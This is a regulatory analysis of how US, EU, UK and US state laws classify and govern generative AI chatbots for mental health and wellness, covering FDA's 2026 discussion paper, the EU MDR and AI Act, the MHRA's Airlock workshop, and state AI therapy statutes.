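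Other companies stay outside the device rules. In 2024, Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personalized wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature to FDA. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She expects many companies to stay there until FDA clarifies what it needs, because they don't want to be the test case.

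### The advisory committee meetings

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met on November 20 and 21, 2024. FDA asked it how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and how to manage their risks afterward. A fact box from Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, lists FDA's concerns at the time. One was that software summarizing a consultation might invent a diagnosis nobody had discussed. Another was that device makers often know little about the design and training data of a foundation model they license, and FDA was unsure what evidence to ask for.

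RAPS reported that the panel debated whether FDA, the manufacturers or the health systems that use the products should be accountable, but did not settle the question. Some members questioned whether FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin, who chairs biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, thought local governance probably mattered more than national because values are often local. He also warned that humanlike answers give users the impression that a chatbot is really intelligent, whether or not it is.

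Interest groups were just as divided, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025). The device lobby AdvaMed argued that FDA's existing powers are sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. The consumer group Public Citizen urged the committee to recommend stricter requirements than the current ones, and wanted makers to disclose how often their products were likely to produce false content.

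The committee turned to mental health in November 2025. FDA began with a hypothetical prescription therapy device for adults diagnosed with major depression. It then asked how the benefits and risks would change if people could buy the device without a prescription, if it diagnosed users itself, or if younger people used it. The later versions are closer to how people already use chatbots, though all have an explicit medical purpose. Members wanted human oversight, particularly for users at risk of suicide, and were warier of products for children.

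Speakers also raised the products that the hypotheticals left out. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. He added that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. FDA has since listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among the documents it is developing. When MedTech Dive asked whether a specific policy on generative AI in mental health was coming, FDA's parent department did not directly answer.

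### The August 2026 discussion paper

FDA followed the meetings with a discussion paper on August 18, 2026, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, and it doesn't propose a policy or tell companies which AI functions are devices. Innolitics quotes FDA's position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." A company therefore has to decide whether its chatbot is a device before the paper's ideas become relevant. Covington warned that formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance came years later.

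FDA's main idea for assessing risk is a two-axis grid. One axis is how directive or independent the software is. At the lowest level, the software gives information that doesn't push the user toward any action, such as a heart disease risk score. At the second, it pushes the user toward an action, such as going to an emergency room. At the third, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest, it acts alone. The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

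By this measure, software that only gives advice can be riskier than software that acts on its own. FDA places advice on adjusting insulin, or on whether chest pain needs emergency care, high on the grid, and a suggestion to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy low. Among functions that act on their own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

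According to Innolitics, FDA judges how directive a response is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a pointed recommendation less directive. Innolitics also says FDA may place software for patients higher on the consequences axis and would assess realistic conversations as a whole. An assistant that starts with breathing exercises and ends by discussing whether to stop an antidepressant would have moved up on both the directiveness and consequences axes.

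Nobody can list everything a user might say to the software, so FDA would test the finished product in a similar way to how medicine assesses doctors. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and judgment on a sample of cases, and supervisors then watch the doctor at work. FDA would begin with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases run without real patients.

The paper lists ten things to test. Three concern safety: whether the device recognizes and escalates emergencies, stays within its purpose, and expresses uncertainty. Four cover clinical skill, including asking the right follow-up questions, calculating doses and communicating without coercion. Two check that performance holds up across repeated runs, long conversations and different groups of patients. The last applies to agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps or use other software.

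FDA would count it as a failure if a device sent everyone to the emergency room or refused reasonable questions. A mental health chatbot could therefore score poorly if it answered every mention of sadness with a crisis line number.

FDA doubts that benchmarks alone would be enough, so it also describes five kinds of clinical confirmation. A company could run the device on past patient inputs, or run it alongside real care while hiding its outputs from clinicians. It could also use actors trained to play patients, have clinicians judge how the device handles real cases, or conduct a prospective study. Riskier devices would need more rigorous confirmation, and some devices would not need a prospective study. If a question has no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with a clinician panel's consensus or with a median clinician. Another AI model could do the grading if it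 were independent and qualified.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do. She also notes that a company can't set a passing score until it has specified what the device should do, and that FDA doesn't explain how to write that specification for software whose outputs vary.

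FDA's last main proposal would let developers of foundation models voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including a model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's commitments to notify customers of updates. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective. FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. A developer that sells mostly to other industries would gain little by filing one.

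### Disagreements over the paper

By the time RAPS's *GenAI* was published, FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents both device makers and foundation model providers, supported the two axes in principle but wanted objective criteria for placing products on them, because two companies could describe similar software differently. It also worried that small differences in description would lead to large differences in regulation, encouraging companies to design around the boundaries. Wellness companies already word their claims to do this.

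The Chamber objected to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasted a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. FDA's position is similar, since it says only that patient use *may* raise the risk. The main difference is that the Chamber's approach would leave FDA to explain why a particular patient product was dangerous, while FDA's would push the company to show why its users could safely rely on it. FDA's starting point seems more sensible for a chatbot that people use alone at night.

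People also disagree about who should be responsible for these devices. Groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also thinks vendors should keep their products working well, but she told MedTech Dive that in her experience they don't always do so.

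FDA has also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, and commentators disagree. Innolitics strongly favors the trade, since a premarket study covers one version of a model and one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested similar trades before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them. A drawback that Innolitics does not dwell on is that monitoring finds a failure after a patient has encountered it. That may be tolerable for a tool that drafts radiology reports for a doctor to check, but it is harder to accept for a chatbot talking to someone who is suicidal.

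Some patient advocates think the paper's scope is too narrow. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of companions and chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Congress would probably need to act for that to happen, because a chatbot with no medical purpose does not meet the definition of a device.

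FDA's authority is uncertain even over products that are plainly devices. Lenz thinks FDA's premarket ideas fit existing processes but that some of the monitoring might need new powers. The lawyers in Law360's report doubted the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and feared confusion between regulators. Because states license doctors, an FDA "competency" assessment could look like a federal license for a machine. The Chamber would avoid the word "competency" and have FDA test specific tasks under defined conditions. If Lenz is right that the assessment amounts to ordinary device testing, FDA probably has the authority to require it, but passing would not entitle the software to practice medicine. McGuireWoods expects state rules on medical practice to help keep clinical AI in a supporting role, with a human clinician making the decisions.

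## How European and British device rules draw the line

Whether a product is a medical device under EU law also depends on what its maker intends, but the EU has no equivalent of FDA's enforcement discretion for wellness claims that name a disease. A company selling the chat assistant in Paris must decide whether the product is a medical device or ordinary software. If it is a device, an outside organization will usually have to review it before sale, and the EU's AI Act may add duties. Britain still uses an older version of the EU rules, under which the same product could face much lighter review.

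### What counts as a device in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) has applied since 2021. Article 2(1) defines a medical device as an instrument, piece of software or other article that its manufacturer intends for one or more "specific medical purposes". These include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting, treating or alleviating disease, and investigating or modifying a "physiological or pathological process or state". Read literally, that last purpose could cover a breathing exercise that slows the pulse.

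Article 2(12) defines intended purpose by the data the manufacturer supplies in the label, the instructions, promotional or sales material and statements, and the clinical evaluation, which is the company's assessment of the medical evidence for its product. The US considers a wider range of evidence, so chat logs full of depressive episodes would probably count for less in Europe.

Recital 19 is the EU's closest equivalent to the American wellness exclusion. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which guide courts in interpreting it but don't create rules. Under recital 19, software is a device when its manufacturer specifically intends it for a medical purpose. General-purpose software is not a device, even when used in a healthcare setting, and neither is software intended for lifestyle and well-being.

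Under recital 19, a stress app can rely on the exclusion for well-being software, and a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT can rely on the one for general-purpose software. The regulation defines neither category. Official guidance gives email, word processing and invoicing as examples of general-purpose software, and these do nothing medical with what a user types. An assistant that discusses a user's symptoms does far more, but recital 19 makes no exception for more capable software. Its developer would have a weaker case if it advertised health advice as a feature, because the advertisement is evidence of intended purpose.

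Article 7 bans misleading claims about devices. A manufacturer may not credit a device with functions it lacks, hide a likely risk or suggest uses beyond its stated purpose. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* points out that the ban covers advertising as well as product information. If a company advertises an untested chatbot as a treatment for anxiety disorder, the claim makes the chatbot a device, and Article 7 forbids the claim because no clinical evidence supports it. A wellness app that exaggerates its effect on stress isn't a device, so ordinary consumer law applies instead of Article 7.

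### Two rulings from the Court of Justice

The EU's highest court interpreted the definition twice under the directive that preceded the regulation. In *Brain Products* (2012), a German company tried to stop a competitor, BioSemi, from selling a system that records electrical activity in the brain without certifying it as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use. The old definition, like the new one, included products for investigating a physiological process, but the court held that such a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer also intends it for a medical purpose. It observed that plenty of sports equipment measures how the body is working and saw no reason to require medical certification for it.

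A breathing exercise app may slow someone's pulse, which changes a physiological process, but that doesn't make the app a device if it has no medical purpose. Congress needed a separate statute to reach a similar result in the United States.

In *Snitem* (2017), a French trade association and Philips challenged a national rule that required extra certification for software that helps doctors prescribe. The court held that a software function is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions, contraindications or excessive doses, but this does not make the rest of the software a device. The function can qualify even though the software never acts in or on the human body. This matters for chatbots, which affect people only through what they read or hear.

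The two rulings point to different answers for a general-purpose assistant. If a user types in her prescriptions and asks whether she can add ibuprofen, the assistant performs much the same check as the French software. But the makers of the French software built it for that check, and *Brain Products* suggests that the ability to do something medical is not enough to make a product a medical device. The assistant probably stays outside the regulation unless its developer promotes this use.

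### Five steps to a decision

Companies apply these rules with the help of the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), usually called MDCG 2019-11. The group consists of representatives of the EU member states, and its guidance is not binding. The European Commission published the first revision on June 17, 2025. According to Sobande's *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (2025), the revision clarified the text, including by mentioning AI, without changing its substance.

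A one-page flowchart, the European Commission's *Is your software a Medical Device?*, sets out the five steps:

1. Is the product software, meaning instructions that turn input data into output data?
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, or does it drive or influence one? If so, device law already covers it. The same goes for a few listed products without a medical purpose.
3. Does it do more with data than store, archive, communicate or simply search it?
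4. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have a medical purpose of its own?

The answers to the first four steps are the same for the chat assistant whichever description the company chooses. It is software and doesn't control medical hardware. It composes new replies, which is well beyond storage or simple search. It also responds to one person's sleep, work and mood, so it passes step 4, unlike a medical atlas or a generic treatment pathway. A company could argue that someone with ordinary stress isn't a patient, but that is the question in step 5.

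If the company advertises that the assistant "helps you manage stress", the claim mentions no disease, so under Recital 19 the assistant falls outside device law at step 5.

Software that claims to treat anxiety disorder is just as clearly a medical device. A May 2025 working draft of the revised guidance included several examples of mental health software that qualifies as a device. One program gives people with depression questionnaires about their mood and chooses exercises and videos based on their answers. Others help people monitor symptoms of schizophrenia or ease symptoms of eating disorders.

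"May help living well with anxiety" is hard to classify. FDA's approved wording has no special status in the EU. People usually speak of "living with" a condition, and the EU definition of a medical device includes alleviating disease as well as treating it. The assistant also chooses exercises based on what the user reports, much like the depression program in the draft. The company could say that everyone feels anxious sometimes and that it is selling healthy habits. But if customers would understand "anxiety" as the disorder, the assistant is probably a device.

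The Medical Device Coordination Group states that the risk of harm, including harm from a malfunction, has no bearing on whether software is a device. Risk matters only afterwards, when the company works out the device's risk class. A wellness chatbot that persuades users to stop taking their medication is therefore not a device unless its maker intends a medical purpose. This lets a company know whether its product is a device before anything goes wrong, but it also means that device regulators can't use evidence of injuries alone to bring a wellness product under their rules.

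Following *Snitem*, the group lets companies divide a program into medical and non-medical modules, and only the medical ones must meet device requirements. The company must clearly mark the boundary between them and include in the medical module every function it needs to work. If a medical module runs inside a host platform, the company must also assess the platform's interface. For example, a start-up that offered an anxiety treatment inside a general chat app would have to show that people could use the treatment safely through that app, even though the app is not a device.

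### Rule 11 and outside review

The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. For most class I devices, the manufacturer checks its own compliance and applies the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. From class IIa upward, the manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent organization that an EU country has designated to audit manufacturers and review their evidence.

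Rule 11 moves most medical software into the higher classes. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. It rises to class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's processes is usually in class IIa. All other software is in class I.

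Read literally, this rule fits therapy chatbots badly. A program that scores depression gives a doctor information for a decision, but one that talks someone through a panic attack may not inform any decision. If so, it would fall into class I, and no notified body would review it. In *Doctor Chatbot*, Hauglid and Mahler (2023) raised a related concern that therapeutic chatbots may end up in the lowest risk class even though they are arguably among the riskier kinds of medical AI.

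The Medical Device Coordination Group reads the rule much more broadly. In its view, providing information for decisions is characteristic of all medical software, so the higher classes are the normal starting point. Its examples of class I software are a fertility app for people trying to conceive and an app that turns symbols into speech for people who have trouble communicating. The group's interpretation isn't binding, but a company that relied on the literal reading would take a considerable legal risk.

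The group also offers a table that combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the importance of the software's information. Software that treats or diagnoses a serious condition is in class IIb, and the group counts depression as serious. The chat assistant would also be in class IIb if the group viewed anxiety disorder as serious, or in class IIa if it viewed the disorder as less serious.

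The assistant could even reach class III, which faces the most demanding review. Rule 22 puts therapeutic devices there if they have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the patient is managed, as an automated defibrillator does. The group applies this to cognitive therapy software that adapts its treatment of depression to its own diagnostic results. An assistant that assessed a user's anxiety every evening and used the result to choose the next exercise, without a clinician, would look very similar. If a specialist chose the therapy instead, the group would put the software in class IIa.

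### How the AI Act attaches to device status

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires a third party to assess it. In practice this means AI devices in class IIa and above. Their makers must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

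These duties apply to a chatbot that isn't a device only if it falls under the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. That list mostly covers areas such as employment and law enforcement, but it also includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data. A wellness assistant that infers stress from someone's voice might therefore be high-risk even though it isn't a medical device, while one that infers it from typed messages would not be.

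Some lighter rules cover nearly every chatbot. Providers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Developers of general-purpose models have their own duties, including technical documentation, whatever their customers build. If a start-up gives a general-purpose system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, the start-up takes on the duties of a high-risk provider.

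By selling the assistant for stress instead of anxiety disorder, a company can therefore avoid both the notified body and the AI Act's requirements on bias and human oversight. Hauglid and Mahler, who analyzed the draft Act, warned that linking the two laws could leave some medical AI systems without suitable rules under either. But the link spares harmless wellness apps a lot of paperwork, and a rule that covered every chatbot able to discuss health would cover nearly all chatbots.

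### Where the reforms stand

On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the device regulation after an evaluation found that the current system caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, *Medical devices*, 2026). The proposal would also change how the AI Act treats medical devices. *Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026), a submission from CPME, an association of European doctors, reproduces the Commission's reasoning that applying both laws in parallel could create overlapping requirements and "stifle innovation".

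Negotiators reached a separate deal on the AI Act in May 2026. The Act's original timetable applied the high-risk duties to products such as medical devices from August 2027, and the Commission had proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. Wery's *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed to a postponement. Medical technologies would remain under the high-risk requirements, according to MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly* (2026). The industry group had wanted rules specific to its sector and said it would keep pressing for them in the device reform.

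In June 2026, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reported broad support for that reform but thought the text needed more work. It adopted its negotiating position on December 8, according to the German testing association TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. In Parliament, the public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, so the current regulation remains in force.

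The TÜV-Verband welcomed parts of the Council's position but warned that it would reduce independent checks and weaken safety requirements for AI. Testing organizations have a financial interest in keeping such checks. Still, outside review is the main difference between a therapy chatbot in class IIa and one in class I, and a reform that moved the software from class IIa to class I would remove that review.

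### Britain's older rules

Great Britain left the EU before the Medical Device Regulation took effect and still applies its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, based on the earlier EU directives. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) uses essentially the same first test as the EU. A product is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, judged by its labeling, instructions and promotional material.

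The MHRA has also issued guidance on whether digital mental health products are devices and which class they belong to. It applies ordinary device law to this software. Claiming that the chat assistant "helps you manage stress" would keep it outside that law, while claiming that it "treats anxiety disorder" would bring it in. "Living well with anxiety" is hard to classify in Britain, as it is in the EU.

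Britain differs more on risk class. Its rules predate the EU's Rule 11, and for software much depends on whether the product allows "direct diagnosis", meaning that it diagnoses a condition on its own, supplies the decisive information, or claims to do a clinician's diagnostic work. A chatbot that offers therapy without diagnosing anyone could plausibly stay in class I, where the maker certifies its own product. In the EU, the same chatbot would probably need certification from a notified body.

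### The Airlock workshop

The MHRA runs the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which companies and officials work through hard cases involving medical AI. On February 5, 2026, it held a workshop on intended purpose for large language models. Participants included patient representatives and people from the MHRA, the National Health Service, industry, academia and NICE, the body that advises the health service on which treatments to use. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records their views and states that these are not agency policy. The simulation was a structured discussion, and nobody tested how the software behaved with patients.

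The discussion centered on two real products. Numan, a digital healthcare provider, positions its AI health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool. It plans to add personalized explanations of blood test results and wanted to know when this would make Nu a medical device. The delegates thought Nu would approach the boundary once it began interpreting a person's own medical data, or once the company claimed that Nu managed, diagnosed or treated a condition.

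TORTUS makes software that transcribes medical consultations and drafts notes, and has declared it a class I device. The company asked when helping with paperwork becomes helping with diagnosis. Delegates worried that as the software improved, doctors would trust it more and stop checking the notes, weakening that safeguard.

Delegates spent much of the discussion on wording. They thought that verbs such as "alleviate", "assess", "diagnose", "reduce" and "screen" in a company's description suggest a medical purpose, as do nouns such as "disorder" and "syndrome", but accepted that no single word was decisive. The same advice can also mean different things in different contexts. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually a lifestyle tip, but delegates felt it could be medical advice when given to a patient taking obesity medication.

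They applied the same approach to what a chatbot tells its users. They considered "You have this disease" to be medical advice that probably makes the product a device, whatever the company's disclaimer says. They did not consider "You may have this disease" medical advice, because it leaves the decision to the user.

This distinction is weak. A developer can easily train a language model to add "may" to everything, and a frightened user might not notice the difference. It is also hard to reconcile with the MHRA's statement, in the same document, that an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis when the user is a layperson. The delegates argued more persuasively that a product's actual functions and risks should matter more than its stated purpose, though that goes beyond current British law, which starts from the manufacturer's intention.

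The group recommended clearer terms, flowcharts and specific thresholds for language models. It also wanted some visibility of wellness products that affect health, without the full quality system required of device makers. Companies whose products are close to the line could publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why their product isn't a device and how they stop it from taking on medical functions. Delegates preferred to restrict what a product will do through technical limits rather than disclaimers, and warned against names such as "Clinical Companion" for products that are not clinical.

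The group also recognized that a company with strict limits might lose users to general-purpose chatbots without any. They said unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice altogether. Some participants sell regulated products and would benefit from such a rule. The concern about competition is still reasonable, since a careful company gains little if its users can get the same advice elsewhere. But a complete ban would also take away general health information that many people find useful, and the group did not explain how a model would distinguish that information from advice.

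### The EU and US tests compared

The three descriptions of the chat assistant lead to these likely results:

| Description | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Helps you manage stress" | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| "May help living well with anxiety" | Possibly a device, but FDA may choose not to enforce | Probably a device if "anxiety" means the disorder | Unclear, for the same reason |
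| "Treats anxiety disorder" | Device, probably class II | Device, at least class IIa and possibly class III | Device, possibly class I |

EU law is stricter than US law when a company names a medical condition, because in the EU a product that counts as a device must follow the device rules even if it seems harmless.

The American test lets regulators consider more evidence than the EU test does, as the WHOOP dispute showed, and FDA considers risk before deciding whether its wellness policy applies. EU regulators look mainly at what the manufacturer has written and said, and they consider risk only when classifying a device.

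A company that sells the assistant in both markets could tell Americans that the assistant "may help living well with anxiety" and rely on FDA's discretion. In Europe, the company would probably have to find a notified body or drop the word "anxiety".

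## State laws on AI therapy

A chat assistant that the FDA leaves unregulated as a wellness product can still be illegal in Illinois. Since 2025, states have passed laws on AI in mental health care, few of which depend on whether a product is a medical device. Some reserve therapy for licensed people. Others restrict what companies may say about their chatbots. A few let chatbots discuss mental health but require companies to take steps such as telling users that they are talking to a machine.

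### Therapy reserved for licensed people

In August 2025, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban covers therapy through "Internet-based artificial intelligence", but it also applies beyond AI (DLA Piper, 2025). For example, an unlicensed person who offered therapy by phone would violate it.

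Illinois defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. This is broader than device law, which is mostly about disease, and could cover even a yoga class, so the exceptions matter a great deal. The Act does not apply to religious counseling, peer support, or self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services". A chatbot cannot count as peer support, because the Act limits that term to help from individuals with lived experience of mental health conditions or recovery from substance use. A company selling a chatbot has to rely on the self-help exception. Although the Act defines therapy by a service's purpose, this exception depends on what the company claims, much as device law does.

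Licensed therapists in Illinois may use AI for scheduling, billing and record keeping, but they need the client's written consent if this involves recording or transcribing sessions. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect emotions or make therapeutic decisions on its own, and they must approve any treatment plan it drafts. A company therefore cannot make a therapy chatbot legal by having a psychologist supervise it.

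The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) reuses much of the Illinois text but is more permissive. It took effect on June 22, 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). Rhode Island's definition of therapy covers services to "diagnose or treat" but leaves out "improve", so a relaxation app is less likely to count as therapy. A licensed professional may let AI communicate therapeutically with an existing patient who consents, and may discuss software that a client has started using independently. Rhode Island kept the self-help exception and added exemptions for approved research and for AI tools that FDA has reviewed and cleared.

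Vermont's governor signed a law on June 17, 2026 that bars companies from offering mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines these services as those that diagnose, treat or address a person's mental health "through therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions". A therapeutic decision is the "final clinical determination" about a diagnosis or about choosing, changing or ending treatment. The definition seems to require both communications and decisions, so a chatbot that only listens and sympathizes would fall outside the law. A company could also argue that its users make every final decision themselves.

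Vermont has no exemption for self-help, but its narrower definition has some of the same effect. Its list of mental health professionals is also broader than the law's purpose suggests, since it includes peer support providers and some unlicensed psychotherapists. A professional may use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law if the professional reviews and approves the services. This includes FDA-authorized software that a professional has prescribed or recommended. According to Seven Days, lawmakers chose to write about AI broadly rather than address chatbots explicitly.

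The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) became law on April 13, 2026. According to Orrick, a law firm that tracks AI statutes, it bans offering therapy through internet-based AI unless a licensed professional provides the services. The professional may not let the AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The law exempts approved research and AI authorized by the federal health department or its Medicare and Medicaid agency. A violation may count as an unfair trade practice.

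### Limits on claims and titles

Tennessee's SB 1580 prohibits anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from representing to the public that the system "is or is able to act as ..." (LexBlog, 2026). The law took effect on July 1, 2026. A company could sell an app in Tennessee that walks people through cognitive behavioral therapy exercises, as long as it did not present the app as a therapist.

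Idaho's rule is weaker. From July 2027, the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) bars companies from "knowingly and intentionally" programming a chatbot to state explicitly that it is designed to provide professional mental health care. The ban doesn't cover hints, and the Act doesn't define such care. The Act also excludes chatbots that deal with "a narrow and discrete topic". A company selling a chatbot only for anxiety could argue that anxiety is such a topic, and if it won, it would be exempt from the Act's only rule on mental health claims. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* reports that Nebraska enacted a similar ban on claims in April 2026.

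California's AB 489 extended a ban on impersonating health care professionals to cover AI, according to the Ohio House's *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots*.

Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since July 1, 2025, prohibits AI providers from stating or implying that their systems can deliver professional mental health care. They may not present a system, or any avatar within it, as a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor. These rules cover claims the system itself makes to users if the provider knowingly caused or programmed it to make them. The law also bans any AI system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it.

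Nevada defines care more narrowly than Illinois does, as services of a kind that professionals typically provide to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illnesses and emotional or behavioral disorders. Its self-help clause protects only advertisements and statements about self-help products that do not purport to provide professional care. The clause does not mention making those products available, so a company with careful advertising could still break the ban on systems programmed to act like therapists.

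Nevada legislators seem to have expected people to keep using AI for their mental health despite the state's ban on AI therapy. The agency that enforces the ban must publish recommended practices for people who turn to AI for relief from a mental health condition.

### Colorado's wellness exemption

For the public, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) mainly restricts claims about AI systems, although Colorado is often listed as a state that bans AI therapy. Since August 12, 2026, nobody may use wording in an AI system's advertising, interface or outputs that represents the system as providing psychotherapy. The wording also may not imply that a licensed professional provides or endorses the output, or that the system is equivalent to one. Companies may not suggest that users' data has protections comparable to therapist-client confidentiality.

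Licensed professionals have stricter duties. A therapist may not let an AI system communicate therapeutically with a client unless the therapist takes part in the exchange in real time, so reading the transcript afterwards is not enough.

Colorado's exemption for wellness tools is the most detailed in these laws. It lists self-help, coaching, guided meditation, journaling, mood monitoring, breathing exercises and several other functions. To qualify, a tool must not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, and it must clearly disclose that it is no substitute for clinical care. The exemption is close to FDA's wellness policy with a required disclaimer added.

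Colorado also exempts products that FDA has authorized, approved, cleared or "granted enforcement discretion" for uses that include behavioral health interventions. A federal decision not to enforce the device rules can thus free a company from a Colorado rule as well. It is unclear how a company would prove it has this discretion, since companies usually judge for themselves whether an FDA policy covers them. The exemption also requires that the product not diagnose or treat mental health disorders. FDA-authorized software that treats depression therefore does not qualify, although one would expect it to be the main beneficiary.

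None of the section's rules on claims, including the one about confidentiality, apply to exempt products. Under a literal reading, a journaling app with the right disclaimer could promise users the same confidentiality a therapist provides without violating the section, although the state's general ban on deceptive advertising would probably still apply.

### Chatbots allowed, with duties

Utah's HB 452 allows mental health chatbots and regulates how they operate. According to Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*, the law covers chatbots built for the sort of private conversation a person might have with a licensed counselor, if a reasonable user would think the chatbot offers therapy. It excludes scripted tools, such as guided meditation apps, and bots that only direct people to a human therapist.

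The chatbot must identify itself as AI before the first use, after any week without use, and whenever a user asks. The company must label advertisements, may not target them using what the user has typed, and may not sell users' health details or messages. The state's consumer protection division can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can impose penalties of up to $5,000. A company that writes a thorough safety policy and files it with the division has a defense against claims that it practiced therapy without a license. The same service would be illegal in Illinois even with such a policy.

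New York focuses on companion chatbots, designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant over time. Since November 5, 2025, these chatbots have had to detect signs of self-harm and refer the user to a crisis hotline. They must also remind users, at the start of each session and every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. Lopopolo reports that the attorney general can seek fines of $15,000 a day, which go into a suicide prevention fund.

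Rhode Island will have an AI companion law in addition to its therapy law from January 1, 2027. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026) describes crisis referrals and reminders like New York's, and annual reports to the attorney general on how often a chatbot's safety protocol was triggered. Those reports could give the state some evidence of how often distressed people talk to these chatbots, which the therapy bans would not provide.

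California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. It adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots and requires independent child safety audits of the companies, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, as can a parent or guardian on the child's behalf. Newsom also vetoed SB 903 that year, a bill on AI in mental health care.

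### Penalties and lawsuits

How much a company has to fear depends on who can bring a case. Six of the statutes compare as follows:

| State | Highest penalty | Main enforcer | Can individuals sue under the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | $10,000 per violation | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | No provision for it |
| Rhode Island (therapy law) | Penalties only for breaches of confidentiality | Executive Office of Health and Human Services | No provision for it |
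| Vermont | Set by the state's consumer protection law | Attorney general | Yes |
| Nevada | $15,000 per violation | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | No provision for it |
| Colorado | Set by the state's consumer protection law | Licensing boards, for professionals | Depends on the consumer protection law |
| Idaho (from July 2027) | $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000, or actual damages if higher | Attorney general | No, expressly ruled out |

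Rhode Island's ban on AI therapy is weaker than it looks, because the health office can investigate a company that offers it but the act sets no fine. Vermont and Tennessee have shorter laws that may worry companies more, because private parties can sue without waiting for an official to act.

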